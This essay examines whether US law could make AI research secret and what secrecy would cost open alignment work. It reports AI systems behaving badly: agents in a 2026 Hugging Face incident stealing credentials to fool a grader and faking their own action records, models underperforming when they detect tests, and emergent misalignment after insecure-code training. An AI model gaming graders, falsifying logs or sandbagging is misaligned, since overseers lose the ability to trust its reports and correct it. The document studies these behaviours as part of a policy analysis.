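### Why the government would need a new law

Mark and Scher think no agency could set up a classification scheme for AI research under existing law. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to settle questions of major political or economic significance, and AI plainly raises such questions. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. NIST can set voluntary standards but can't enforce them. President Biden's AI order relied partly on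 the Defense Production Act, but that law is meant to secure supplies for national defence and is a poor basis for banning publications.

The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 somewhat weaken this argument, because the Commerce Department relied on existing law to impose them and lifted them before any court ruled on its authority. An administration in a hurry may act first and leave the legal question to judges. But the export rules exempt published research, so the department would find it much harder to use them to stop a paper.

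Mark and Scher also want Congress to exempt the new agency from the usual rulemaking steps. The White House budget office can take up to 90 days to review a proposed rule and another 90 to review the final one, with a month or two of public comment in between. Getting permission to collect information from companies takes up to 208 days by their count, though the steps they list add up to 268. They reasonably worry that rules made this slowly would be out of date when they took effect. But without public comment, researchers would lose their best chance to point out that a definition of secret research covers their safety work.

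### Research as speech

Courts have long treated academic research as speech that the First Amendment protects. The Supreme Court has never adopted the legal scholar Robert Bork's 1971 argument that only political speech deserves protection, a rule that would leave out science. Mark and Scher expect commercial research to receive protection too, though perhaps less.

One view is that the First Amendment would protect training algorithms, since people write, read and discuss them, much like the encryption program in *Bernstein*. On this view, model weights are probably unprotected because nobody reads them for ideas. If so, the government could restrict a finished model more easily than the science behind it, which is what a research secrecy law would target.

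A law making AI research secret would impose a prior restraint, which American courts presume to be unconstitutional. The presumption comes from *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). A state court had shut down a Minneapolis newspaper that accused local officials of tolerating gangsters, and the Supreme Court reversed the order by five votes to four. The Court allowed for a few exceptions, such as stopping a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime.

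Forty years later, the government asked the courts to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American policy in Vietnam. In *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the newspapers because the government had not met its "heavy burden" of justification. The Court's unsigned opinion was very short, and every justice also wrote separately.

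The test lawyers now quote comes from one of those separate opinions in *New York Times Co. v. United States*, by Justice Potter Stewart. He thought the government was right about some of the documents, but he voted for the newspapers because he could not say that disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people". Mark and Scher present this as the Court's test. Only one other justice joined Stewart's opinion, so a future court would have some room to adopt a looser test.

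A secrecy law for AI would also put the government in a stronger position than it had in the Pentagon Papers case in 1971, when several justices in the majority stressed that no statute authorised the orders it wanted. The judge who blocked *The Progressive*'s article on the hydrogen bomb gave weight to the Atomic Energy Act, which did authorise such an order. But neither a statute nor a treaty can lower the constitutional standard. The usual authority on treaties is *Reid v. Covert* (1957), in which the Supreme Court refused to let an international agreement override the Bill of Rights.

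Congress could instead punish people after they publish. Judges would still ask whether the law was narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest, because it would restrict speech based on its content. The government's best precedent is *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). The Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving designated terrorist groups any training, even in resolving conflicts peacefully, and did not require proof that the groups were about to attack.

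Mark and Scher use *Holder* to support restrictions on releasing models, where the harm may also lie in the future. The case gives less support for restricting research papers, because the Court stressed that people remained free to speak independently of the groups, as scientists usually do when they publish. Prosecutors also have a practical reason to avoid trials over research papers, since proving the case may require them to reveal more of the secret.

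### Licensing and the film censors

Some laws require people to get permission before they speak. Courts may accept these licensing schemes if the procedure protects the applicant well enough. The leading case concerns a Baltimore cinema manager, Ronald Freedman, who showed a film without first submitting it to Maryland's censors. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the U.S. Supreme Court required three safeguards:

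1. The censor must prove that the film is speech the Constitution does not protect.
2. Any restraint before a judge rules must be as short as possible and only preserve the existing situation.
3. The courts must reach a final decision promptly.

Maryland's scheme had none of these safeguards. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that the exhibitor had to start the court case, that the film stayed banned however long the case took, and that nothing assured a prompt ruling. In *Teitel Film Corp. v. Cusack* (1968), the Court also rejected Chicago's film ordinance, which allowed more than seven weeks of administrative steps before anyone went to court and didn't assure a prompt decision by a judge.

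Mark and Scher apply these safeguards to licences for releasing AI models, and they expect a carefully designed scheme to survive a court challenge. The prepublication review in Scher's later paper is closer to Maryland's film censorship. It is still only a sketch, with no deadline, no role for a court and no rule on who bears the burden of proof. Scher suggests that automated screening could speed up the review, but speed is only part of what *Freedman* requires.

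A law would have a much better chance of being upheld than one with open-ended review if it gave the agency ten days to approve a paper or go to court, gave the judge another thirty to rule, and let the author publish if either missed the deadline. But even a fast and fair procedure might not be enough, because the government would still need a strong enough reason to ban that particular paper. Maryland's censors were looking for obscenity, which the First Amendment doesn't protect, while a paper on machine learning is ordinary protected speech.

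### Speculative risk and the incidents of 2026

Mark and Scher call research classification a sound policy, but they doubt that most bans on publishing AI research would pass Stewart's test. When the government went to court over the hydrogen bomb article, everyone knew what such a bomb could do. In September 2025, Mark and Scher could point to no comparable destruction by AI. They also found no clear precedent for a prior restraint based on a speculative risk, even a risk of extinction. Stewart's test requires that publication will "surely" cause harm, which is hard to show with a forecast that experts dispute.

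The incidents of 2026 provide some of the missing evidence. Government lawyers can cite the Hugging Face break-in, in which AI systems took serious unauthorised actions outside a test, and the bypass of Fable 5's safeguards that led to the June export controls. A judge would probably now accept that the government has a compelling interest in controlling the most capable models.

The government would still find it very hard to meet Stewart's test for a research paper. The break-in was serious, but it fell well short of irreparable damage to the nation. The models carried it out, and no published paper is known to have caused it. Classifying research papers would probably not have prevented the attack, because the developer was testing its own models and already knew how to build them.

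A paper on training methods could cause similar harm only if someone obtained enough chips, used the methods to train a model, and then misused the model or lost control of it. Building a bomb from the hydrogen bomb article would also have taken many further steps, and the judge blocked its publication anyway. But that article described a weapon, while a paper on a more efficient training method describes something that people mostly use to build ordinary products.

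The incidents are therefore much better evidence for controlling models than for classifying papers. The main exception would be a paper with something readers could use at once, such as the exact prompt that makes a popular model write attack code. The harm would be direct and might start within hours, but it might not be irreparable if the developer could fix the model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in less than three weeks. But nobody can recall downloaded copies of an open-weight model. A court might well uphold an order to remove that one passage from the paper.

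The three findings from the invented two-week visit are much less dangerous than a working exploit. Nobody can attack anything by knowing that a model holds back when it detects a test, or by knowing how to reveal this. The score of 55 might interest a hostile government, but it is hard to see how publishing it would *surely* cause the kind of damage Stewart described.

### Researchers who signed an agreement

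Researchers who agree to restrictions on publishing have a much weaker claim under the First Amendment, as the former CIA officer found in *Snepp*. Congress could therefore require similar promises from anyone who wants government-brokered access, secret test questions or federal research money. Scher and colleagues suggest a country could begin restricting research by focusing on publication and funding.

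In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court held that the government may choose what its grants pay for, but may not use them to control what recipients say outside the funded programme. A researcher's promise to submit the findings of a funded two-week visit for review would probably be valid, but a promise to submit everything she later writes about AI would be much harder to defend, unless she had also received classified information.

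These agreements would not affect a student who tests a downloaded model on her own computer. A secrecy law for AI would make the most difference to people like her, because existing rules barely apply to them, but they would also have the strongest constitutional case against it.

### The best reply on each side

Supporters of a secrecy law can reply that demanding proof of an unprecedented disaster before acting is unreasonable, because nobody can take back a published algorithm, while a judge can later lift a mistaken ban. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable, given that governments take strict precautions against far smaller risks in the nuclear industry. The Pentagon Papers were a history of past decisions, so a test written for them may not suit research that could help someone build an uncontrollable machine. Congress could also hold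 hearings, define the dangerous research narrowly and let judges review each decision quickly.

Opponents can reply that this argument, like the judge's reasoning in *The Progressive*, could justify banning almost any paper, including an alignment paper that might reduce the danger. Restricted Data covers a fairly small subject, but AI research is the everyday work of a huge field. Scher and colleagues put attendance at the top AI conferences at about 70,000 people.

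Scher speculatively estimates that making frontier AI research a crime would cut the effort going into it to 1–10% of its earlier level. A broad law would also discourage work it didn't ban, because many researchers in neighbouring areas, including alignment, would probably avoid anything close to an unclear legal boundary. Researchers abroad could keep publishing unless their countries passed similar laws.

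The arguments against a broad secrecy law are stronger than those for it. Congress could probably ban the publication of a few kinds of ready-to-use dangerous material if it set short deadlines and gave judges the final decision. A law requiring licences for the most capable models would have an even better chance of surviving in court. A law that made AI research in general secret from the moment it was created would probably fail in court when the government first used it against someone who had not signed a secrecy agreement, unless AI had by then caused a disaster much worse than the Hugging Face break-in.

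## What secrecy would do to open alignment research

A law making AI research secret would probably fail in court, but existing rules can keep some findings from people who want to build on them. Nobody seems to have measured how this affects alignment research, and measuring it would be hard because outsiders can't count papers that never appeared. The best evidence comes from findings that became public in 2025 and 2026. Later researchers recorded what they took from these findings, so we can make a decent guess at which steps in their work would have failed without publication.

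### Repeating an experiment

In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported a strange result they called *emergent misalignment*. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, extra training on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. When asked about subjects unrelated to code, the model then sometimes praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice or said it wanted to harm people. A copy trained on secure code didn't behave this way.

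OpenAI soon repeated the experiment on its own model. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) got the same effect from insecure code and then from bad advice about health, law and car maintenance. They looked for the cause with a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into separate features, some of which people can interpret. They compared 2.1 million features before and after the harmful training and narrowed them down to ten that strongly controlled the misbehaviour. The most important one was associated with toxic characters. Turning it up made ordinary GPT-4o malicious, and turning it down suppressed the misbehaviour in the retrained models. The feature's activity sometimes rose before ordinary tests detected anything wrong, so they proposed monitoring it as an early warning.

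Outsiders told a developer about a fault in its own product, and the developer explained the likely mechanism in return. Other researchers need the training data, the questions and a model to try them on to repeat an experiment, and secrecy rules can keep any of these from them.

Replication also showed that the effect was less general than it first seemed. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, confirmed it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models trained on insecure code, both very large. They also noted that the best-known results came from eight questions that Betley's team had picked afterwards for their interesting answers. GPT-4o misbehaved about 20% of the time on those, compared with 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. An agency that had only the original result might have greatly overestimated the risk in smaller models.

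### Finding mistakes

Wang and colleagues found that further training on 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment. Less than a year later, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that such remedies can hide the problem.

Researchers trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation. The model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate rose to 22.3% when they told it to format its answers as Python code, as in the insecure training examples. Training on 10,000 harmless examples after the insecure code didn't remove the effect either. A developer who trusted the 2025 remedy could have released a model that passed the usual safety test and misbehaved when people used it for programming.

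The same paper corrected the original study. Betley's team had found no emergent misalignment in models trained on insecure code that users had requested for teaching purposes. Betley and his new co-authors did find it in GPT-4.1 when their questions included cues from the training data.

Another remedy is *inoculation prompting*, which means telling the model during training that the bad behaviour is acceptable in this setting. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested it on models that had learned to cheat at their tasks and found that it kept their misalignment close to that of models that never learned to cheat. Dubiński and colleagues found that, after this training, even an innocent instruction can set off the misbehaviour if it is worded like the inoculation prompt. Someone with access to only one of these papers would misjudge how safe the technique is.

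Some corrections are less conclusive. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) first thought that 40 good examples could repair a misaligned model. Then they noticed that their safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when they matched the lengths, most of the apparent rapid recovery disappeared. Their finding doesn't refute OpenAI's result, because they generated the safe answers themselves and tested only one model, with 14 billion parameters. But it gives other researchers who measure recovery a reason to check the length of the answers.

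*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) argues that a misalignment rate depends on which model judges the answers, where the researchers set the cut-off and which questions they ask, and that two models with similar rates can misbehave in different ways. If a government report gave a rate but kept the method secret, readers would learn very little from the number.

A closed group might have caught some of these errors, but judging by this record, it would probably have caught fewer or taken longer. The people who found the errors used different models, questions and controls from the people who made them, and they needed no permission to look.

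### Reusing tests and data

Published tests save later researchers a lot of work. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) applied 100 questions from the original study to new models. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) reused public data that other researchers had written to make models misbehave. When a model saw eight examples of risky financial advice as demonstrations of how to answer, 32.4% of its scored answers to other questions were misaligned, compared with 0.7% when it saw the same advice as documents.

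Researchers can also apply published methods where more data is available. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, applied an approach like OpenAI's to four models with downloadable weights. They then searched a million web documents from an open collection of training text for the source of the harmful features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Outsiders can't do this for GPT-4o because its training data is private.

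If someone had kept the original paper secret for a year and the follow-ups had come at the same pace, OpenAI's study would have appeared in mid-2026 and the warning about hidden misalignment in spring 2027. The delay might have been shorter, because any customer who could retrain GPT-4o could have found the effect by accident. Outsiders could not rediscover a finding about an unreleased model this way, because they cannot retrain it.

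### Checking what a developer says

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best recent example of outsiders changing a public account of what AI models did. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits its autonomous AI models also compromised credentials on other platforms* reports that Hugging Face's analysis counted about 17,600 actions and concluded that the models had tried to steal test answers. People had thought one or two agents were responsible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

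On 26 August, two METR researchers and one from Redwood published a different account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Many of the agents had impossible tasks. They had already worked out how to generate the correct answers, but they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained the wrong way. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

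If agents want to steal answers, a developer can hide the answers better, but that won't help much if the agents want to fool whoever grades them. Some of the agents had also learned to fake the record of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small tests of the technique. A developer who relies on such records to catch misbehaviour would want to know this.

The motive is still in dispute. *Deviant Machines* (2026) compares the accounts by Hugging Face, METR and OpenAI, including OpenAI's statement that the grader never checked the method the agents were worried about. Readers can weigh the three accounts only because all three are public.

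Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the original incident. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the main model was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Wijk and colleagues couldn't query it even while working at OpenAI's offices. But others could rebuild the situation from the published descriptions. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) gave agents an impossible task and a message board with ready-made exploits. GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, combined several of the exploits to steal an access token. So at least some of this behaviour isn't unique to OpenAI's unreleased model, although the experimenters made the attack easier by supplying the exploits.

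*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) got a mixed result. Agents began to coordinate when a single line in their configuration listed a shared board, but they didn't pass access keys to one another, because none of the 233 agents that held a key opened the board. *The Hugging Face cascade* also drew on the published account, comparing its timeline of agents joining in with a model of how revolutions spread that had previously been tested only in simulations.

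If OpenAI had kept both August reports private, the public would still have known about the attack, since Hugging Face was the victim and free to describe it. But people would probably have been wrong about how many agents were involved and had a doubtful explanation of why the agents did it. Researchers would also have had much less to imitate in the later experiments.

There is a serious objection to calling this an outside check, because OpenAI set the dates, agreed the seven questions in advance, supplied the data and could remove any non-public information from the report. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* argued that it was not independent in any sense, since OpenAI could refuse future access to investigators it disliked. That goes too far, because Wijk and colleagues took no payment, published the terms and stated that, except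 where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. But alignment researchers would want to know how training produced the behaviour more than almost anything else in the report. That question was outside the investigation's scope, and one of the noted redactions concerns how the main model was trained.

METR wants independent researchers to investigate the most serious incidents, or at least review the companies' investigations, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. If that became routine, investigators would depend less on one company's goodwill.

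Findings about released models are easier to check. In November 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, reported that the safeguards on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had failed to stop its investigators from developing detailed plans for terrorist attacks (Dille, 2026, *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds*). Anyone who doubts the conclusion can try the products, and the companies can answer in public. AP drew a comparison with cars, noting that the government's road safety agency shares its crash-test data with the public, while the American AI testing centre has stopped publishing.

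Outsiders can check the government's claims. While the export controls on Anthropic's models were in force in June, more than 100 cybersecurity experts wrote that the Mythos models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Many of them based that judgment on their regular use of other models for the same work.

### Students, foreign researchers and other governments

Export licensing and clearance rules would exclude some of the people who did this work. Of the five follow-ups to the emergent misalignment paper whose authors are named above, three came wholly or partly from institutions outside the United States: one from Bonn, one from Jerusalem, and one from a team spread across Warsaw, London and Berkeley. The sample is small and doesn't show anyone's citizenship. But an American rule that limited the original data to American institutions would have kept it from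 most of the people who corrected or extended the result.

The effect on students is mostly inference. Doctoral students need publications to graduate and find jobs, so a project that may end in a report they can't publish is a risky choice. Supervisors would probably steer students, including Americans whom the rule would allow to take part, toward other projects.

Governments could also lose a way of reassuring each other. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists shared safety research and joint scientific work on safety among measures that might build trust between countries racing to develop AI. It separately suggests that governments look for secret AI projects by tracking experts who have stopped publishing. If well-known safety researchers stopped publishing because their work had become secret, a rival government could easily mistake a programme to control AI for one building a more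 powerful system, though nobody has shown that this has happened.

### Topics researchers might avoid

Researchers may also avoid a subject because they fear its results could be made secret later. The closest evidence is that firms moved away from the technology classes in which they had received wartime patent secrecy orders. No similar study of AI researchers seems to exist.

The alignment research most exposed to this fear makes models worse on purpose. Dubiński and colleagues wrote recipes with poisonous ingredients to see whether a model's bad behaviour would spread. Vetter and colleagues reported pushing aligned models to misalignment rates of up to 62% by adjusting single features. A cautious university lawyer could read either paper as a manual for sabotage, although both help people recognise and repair damaged models.

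So far there is little sign that researchers are retreating from open alignment work. The halt to the American centre's reports began in June 2026, and at least five of the papers on emergent misalignment described above appeared between July and November. Work on them may have begun before the halt, though, and none appears to have needed government-brokered access, so the current restrictions could still be discouraging researchers who do need it.

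### What a year's delay costs

AI progress is often measured by the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. According to recent estimates, including one Anthropic published in June 2026, this length doubles about every four months. At that rate, it would double three times during a one-year delay, an eightfold increase.

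| Delay | Where it could come from | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | An agency's time limit for deciding whether to classify an outsider's finding | 0.25 | 1.2 times |
| 44 days | The gap between the last day METR and Redwood investigated and their report | 0.36 | 1.3 times |
| 1 year | A long review, or an instruction not to publish | 3 | 8 times |
| 5 years | The longest protection for joint findings under a cooperative research agreement | 15 | About 33,000 times |

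The last row is not a forecast, because the trend may not last that long. The result is also sensitive to the doubling time. If it were seven months instead of four, the change over a year would be a little more than threefold.

With eightfold growth in a year, if the best model could complete two-hour tasks when an official withheld a finding about it, the best model a year later could complete sixteen-hour tasks. The tested model would probably have lost its lead long before then. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one capabilities index, and the median time a model has spent in first place on it is about seven weeks.

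Scores become outdated fastest. After a year, the score of 55 from the hypothetical two-week visit would be a poor guide to the most capable models in use, though it would still be useful as a point on a trend. The doubling time comes from old published scores.

The method that detected the model holding back could work on next year's models, and so could an explanation of why models hold back, if researchers found one. The emergent misalignment papers are decent evidence for this, since people were still using the 2025 questions and training data in 2026, often on other models. Methods do become less useful over time. Schreiber and Goldstein replaced the eight original questions with 240 prompts, and a developer can train a model to pass a test the developer knows. But other researchers can't improve a method they haven't seen.

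Delaying publication can do harm even if the finding will still be true in a year. When a method is withheld for a year, nobody outside uses it during that time, and everything that builds on it starts later.

### What secrecy can offer researchers

Some research can be done only in private. The METR and Redwood team read unredacted transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI staff answered their questions. OpenAI probably shared more because it could remove confidential material before publication, though this is unproven.

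Government testers can run tests that open projects cannot. According to the Associated Press article *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026), Anthropic and American intelligence agencies tried a Mythos model on highly secure government systems, and it identified weaknesses within hours. Staff with clearances could start on repairs without waiting for a paper.

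The same test also gives an idea of what outsiders lose. Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that, according to the head of the NSA, the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems". The official who spoke to Associated Press said only that the model had identified vulnerabilities, and that this didn't mean it could exploit them in that time. Anyone judging how dangerous Mythos is would want to know whether it broke in or only found weaknesses, but the public can't tell.

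### Could a closed community replace open review?

Secret research can have reviewers. An agency could give a model to several cleared teams, let them see each other's results and reward them for finding mistakes. If the teams were large and independent enough, they might catch many of the errors that outside scientists catch now.

METR and Redwood used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits in six days on one incident. That would be 4% of the American testing centre's annual budget, excluding staff pay. The centre could once share findings with other researchers, but analysts think this is unlikely to continue if security agencies gain more control, according to a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times.

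The Hugging Face investigation also shows how easily even a good small team can make mistakes. Wijk and colleagues planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but they returned twice because their data had gaps, and substantially revised the report each time. Because there was far too much material to read, they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had itself taken part in the attack. They caught some of its mistakes late and expected that others remained. Readers know to be careful with the findings because the report discloses these problems. A secret report might disclose them too, but far fewer people could act on the warning.

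Even a well-funded closed programme would have to decide in advance which questions were worth the time of its few cleared staff. It might pass over claims that looked settled, though the most useful corrections were often to such claims. The original emergent misalignment paper led to at least nine others described here, on subjects as different as internal features, answer length and poisonous recipes. One research director would probably not have ordered all of them.

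Openness also has risks. A safety report on the break-in helped inspire work on making groups of agents more capable. After reading it, one group wondered what similar agents could achieve on a worthwhile problem, and *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes the resulting experiment. Some details are too dangerous to publish at all.

A closed community could probably replace open review for narrow practical questions, such as whether a particular model can break into a particular government network. The test is secret anyway, and the people who can fix the problem already have the answer. But a closed community would be a poor replacement for open review in research on why models misbehave and whether a remedy works. Progress on those questions in 2025 and 2026 came largely from people whom no agency had selected, several of whom showed that an earlier published answer was wrong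 or incomplete.

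## Which findings to restrict and how to publish the rest

Even supporters of open research would mostly give a developer time to block a working jailbreak before anyone published it. It is harder to decide whether to restrict findings that help attackers a little and defenders a lot, or that make models both safer and more capable.

### What attackers and defenders gain

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) compare how much a publication helps people who want to do harm with how much it helps people trying to prevent it. Attackers gain little if they would have learned the same thing anyway or lack the skill to use it. The attackers who gain most are in what they call a "Goldilocks zone", where people can apply a result but could not have discovered it. Who is in this zone depends on what the researcher releases. A new idea helps experts who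 hadn't thought of it, finished code helps people with less skill, and trained weights help people who can't afford to train a model.

Defenders gain if the paper tells them something new, if it leads more people to work on a remedy, and if the remedy works and can cheaply reach everyone who needs it. Ordinary software flaws usually meet these conditions, because programmers can often write a patch within weeks and send it out over the internet. But when a researcher showed in 2003 how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, the only complete remedy was to replace the system of locks. Publishing the design of an enrichment centrifuge would help defenders even less, because it doesn't help anyone build better shelters against nuclear weapons.

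Shevlane and Dafoe thought that AI researchers had borrowed their arguments for openness too readily from computer security. AI misuse often exploits ordinary social habits, which nobody can patch. For example, criminals had already faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone, and people can't easily stop recognising each other by voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would harm security more than help it in a significant fraction of cases. However, they left out the other benefits of science, so their conclusion doesn't settle whether to publish.

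Under the framework, the case for publishing most alignment findings is stronger. The framework mainly concerns deliberate misuse, but according to an appendix, a key remedy for defective technology is to fix it. If a model on a company's servers deceives its testers, the company can retrain it for every user at once, provided someone knows how. A downloadable model is more like the master keys, because nobody can recall the copies. Even then, an attacker can do very little with the fact that a model underperforms in tests.

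Test methods carry a different risk, because people can use a published test to train a model that evades it. The team that built Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, used their detector to filter its output. The articles that got through were harder to detect unless the team retrained the detector on many of them. A developer could similarly train a model to evade a published test of whether it is holding back, perhaps unintentionally.

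### Alignment results that also advance capabilities

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher works, announced in its *2018 update* (2018) that it would keep most of its results internal by default, not just the dangerous details. Releasing a result would require an explicit decision, usually because MIRI expected a specific safety benefit. MIRI confirmed in its *2018 in review* (2019) that the policy covered its research overall.

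MIRI was trying to clarify basic concepts, such as what it means to aim a powerful AI system at a chosen goal, and could not predict who would find the answers useful. It compared two kinds of mathematics. An alignment result resembling interval arithmetic, which tracks the error in a calculation without speeding it up, would be safe to share. A result resembling probability theory, which was central to the discovery of machine learning, could help people build more capable systems years later.

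The institute also had a practical reason. Its researchers had been avoiding some ideas because they worried where they might lead, and they reported thinking more freely in closed meetings. The institute expected substantial drawbacks, including less scientific feedback and more trouble recruiting staff and raising money, but thought its research would go faster overall.

It is hard to tell whether the policy worked. The *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* marked a turn away from technical research towards policy and outreach, so the closed programme evidently made less progress than MIRI had hoped. But the research may have been too difficult under any policy, and outsiders can't judge unpublished results.

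The worry about capabilities is reasonable, as the history of training models on people's ratings shows, but it is a poor basis for a government rule. MIRI admitted that nobody can easily predict which ideas a basic insight will lead to, so an official who applied the test cautiously would withhold much of the field's best work. MIRI could also choose to later publish results it had withheld, which a researcher under a government restriction can't do.

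### Rediscovery and repair

One argument against restriction is that attackers will find the same weakness themselves. When OpenAI held back the larger versions of its GPT-2 language model in 2019, two master's students at Brown University built and released their own version to show how easily a malicious group could do it. Shevlane and Dafoe answer that researchers should consider all potential attackers, including the many with less talent and computing power than a hostile state. They also reject the excuse that somebody else will soon publish anyway, and say researchers should ask which decision they would want the whole field to make.

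The reply is weak for an unreleased model, because outsiders can't test it, but becomes much stronger once the developer releases the model to the public. Restrictions on findings about an unreleased model should therefore normally end on the day of its release, except for details that would still help someone carry out an attack.

Another reply is that unpublished flaws go unrepaired. Government testers can tell the developer privately, which may be enough for a jailbreak that works on one model. It is much less likely to be enough for a fault that several companies' models share, because the other companies may never hear about it. A busy developer can also put off the repair more easily when the flaw is private. Shevlane and Dafoe, citing the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2017 paper on openness in AI development, add that outsiders can't hold laboratories accountable for safety without seeing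 which projects they are pursuing.

A sensible default would be to withhold whatever would let a reader carry out an attack now, until that attack no longer works, and to publish observations of behaviour, explanations and general methods. The arrangements below are ways of applying that default when the researcher and the government disagree about a particular passage.

### Summaries, annexes and disclosure deadlines

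The simplest arrangement is a public summary with a restricted annex. The American and British institutes published useful accounts of pre-release tests in 2024, and the British one still does. An annex works best when the public part contains enough for other researchers to test the claim on their own models. It fails if the people who need it can't get it, which was the obstacle to redacting the H5N1 papers. An annex can also quickly become pointless, because a published result often leads other people to produce the tools its author left out.

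In *coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, the person who finds a flaw tells whoever can repair it, waits until an agreed deadline, and then publishes. The deadline gives them a reason to repair the flaw quickly, and the researcher doesn't need their permission to publish once it passes. In computer security the wait is often only about a month, according to one of the students who copied GPT-2.

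This arrangement would suit most jailbreaks of models that run on a company's servers. Anthropic blocked the bypass of Fable 5 in less than three weeks, though it was under unusual pressure from an export ban. The arrangement works badly for open-weight models, since some users will keep the flawed copy. It also works badly for a tendency to deceive, because a developer may not know how to remove it, and an apparent repair may only hide it, as the work on conditional misalignment showed. For such findings, the deadline should expire even if there is no repair, because the developer may need other researchers to find one.

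### The cryptographers' voluntary review

Cryptography provides the best historical test of a voluntary arrangement. In 1977 an employee of the National Security Agency warned an engineering society in a letter that speakers at its upcoming symposium might break export law. The agency's director later denied trying to suppress academic work, and a Senate committee found that the employee had acted on his own. The symposium went ahead, but faculty advisers presented some graduate students' papers to secure the universities' backing. The secrecy orders on the cipher device and the voice scrambler followed in 1978.

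In 1980 the American Council on Education, an association of universities and colleges, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group to find a compromise. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes its nine members as mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. They rejected compulsory review, partly because they had no security clearances and felt unable to judge how much secrecy the agency needed.

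*Report of the Public Cryptography Study Group* (Denning, 1981) sets out the group's plan for the NSA to review cryptography manuscripts. The NSA would invite authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal. It would return them promptly and explain any changes it wanted as far as it could. Authors who disagreed could go to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. Nobody had to take part, and authors and publishers could ignore the advice.

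By 1982 the agency had reviewed about 46 papers. It thought two of them affected national security, and everyone involved was satisfied with how those cases were settled. This result is encouraging, but authors who expected trouble could have withheld their papers.

George Davida, whose cipher device had been under one of the 1978 secrecy orders, was the only member to dissent. He thought it too hard to separate basic research from knowledge useful for real systems, and feared that voluntary review would lead to compulsory review. The NSA also had concerns. It worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through because journals were reviewing manuscripts at the same time as the agency. Congress never made the review compulsory, but the agency's checks on papers for open meetings were among several controls that provoked conflict with academics, according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's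 Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996).

Wallerstein pointed out that cryptography had some features other fields lacked, though he didn't judge whether the scheme would work in those fields. Cryptography then had a few dozen researchers who published fewer than 100 papers a year, and the NSA used cryptography itself and understood it well. AI research as a whole is far too large for such a scheme. But the number of outside researchers with government-brokered access is probably closer to a few dozen, and the officials who arranged the access should understand the work. A voluntary review could plausibly work for that group, especially if researchers who didn't follow the advice were still invited back.

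### Guides, time limits and appeals

A review goes faster if everyone knows beforehand what is sensitive. A classification guide could list both what is secret and what stays open. For example, it could leave descriptions of unprompted behaviour, statistical methods and results on public benchmarks open, but restrict working exploits and secret test questions. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) points to a similar division in export control, where for decades officials published the thresholds, such as key lengths for encryption, but kept their methods for assessing products classified.

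A classification guide needs precise wording, and ISOO found that some existing guides left too much of the decision to the user. Numerical thresholds also go out of date. De Mooy notes that several laws and bills define powerful models by the computing used to train them, usually 10^26 operations in American proposals and 10^25 in the European Union's AI Act, although a small amount of further training can change what a model can do without pushing it over the threshold. A guide that listed kinds of content would stay accurate longer than one that listed scores, but officials would still have to revise it often.

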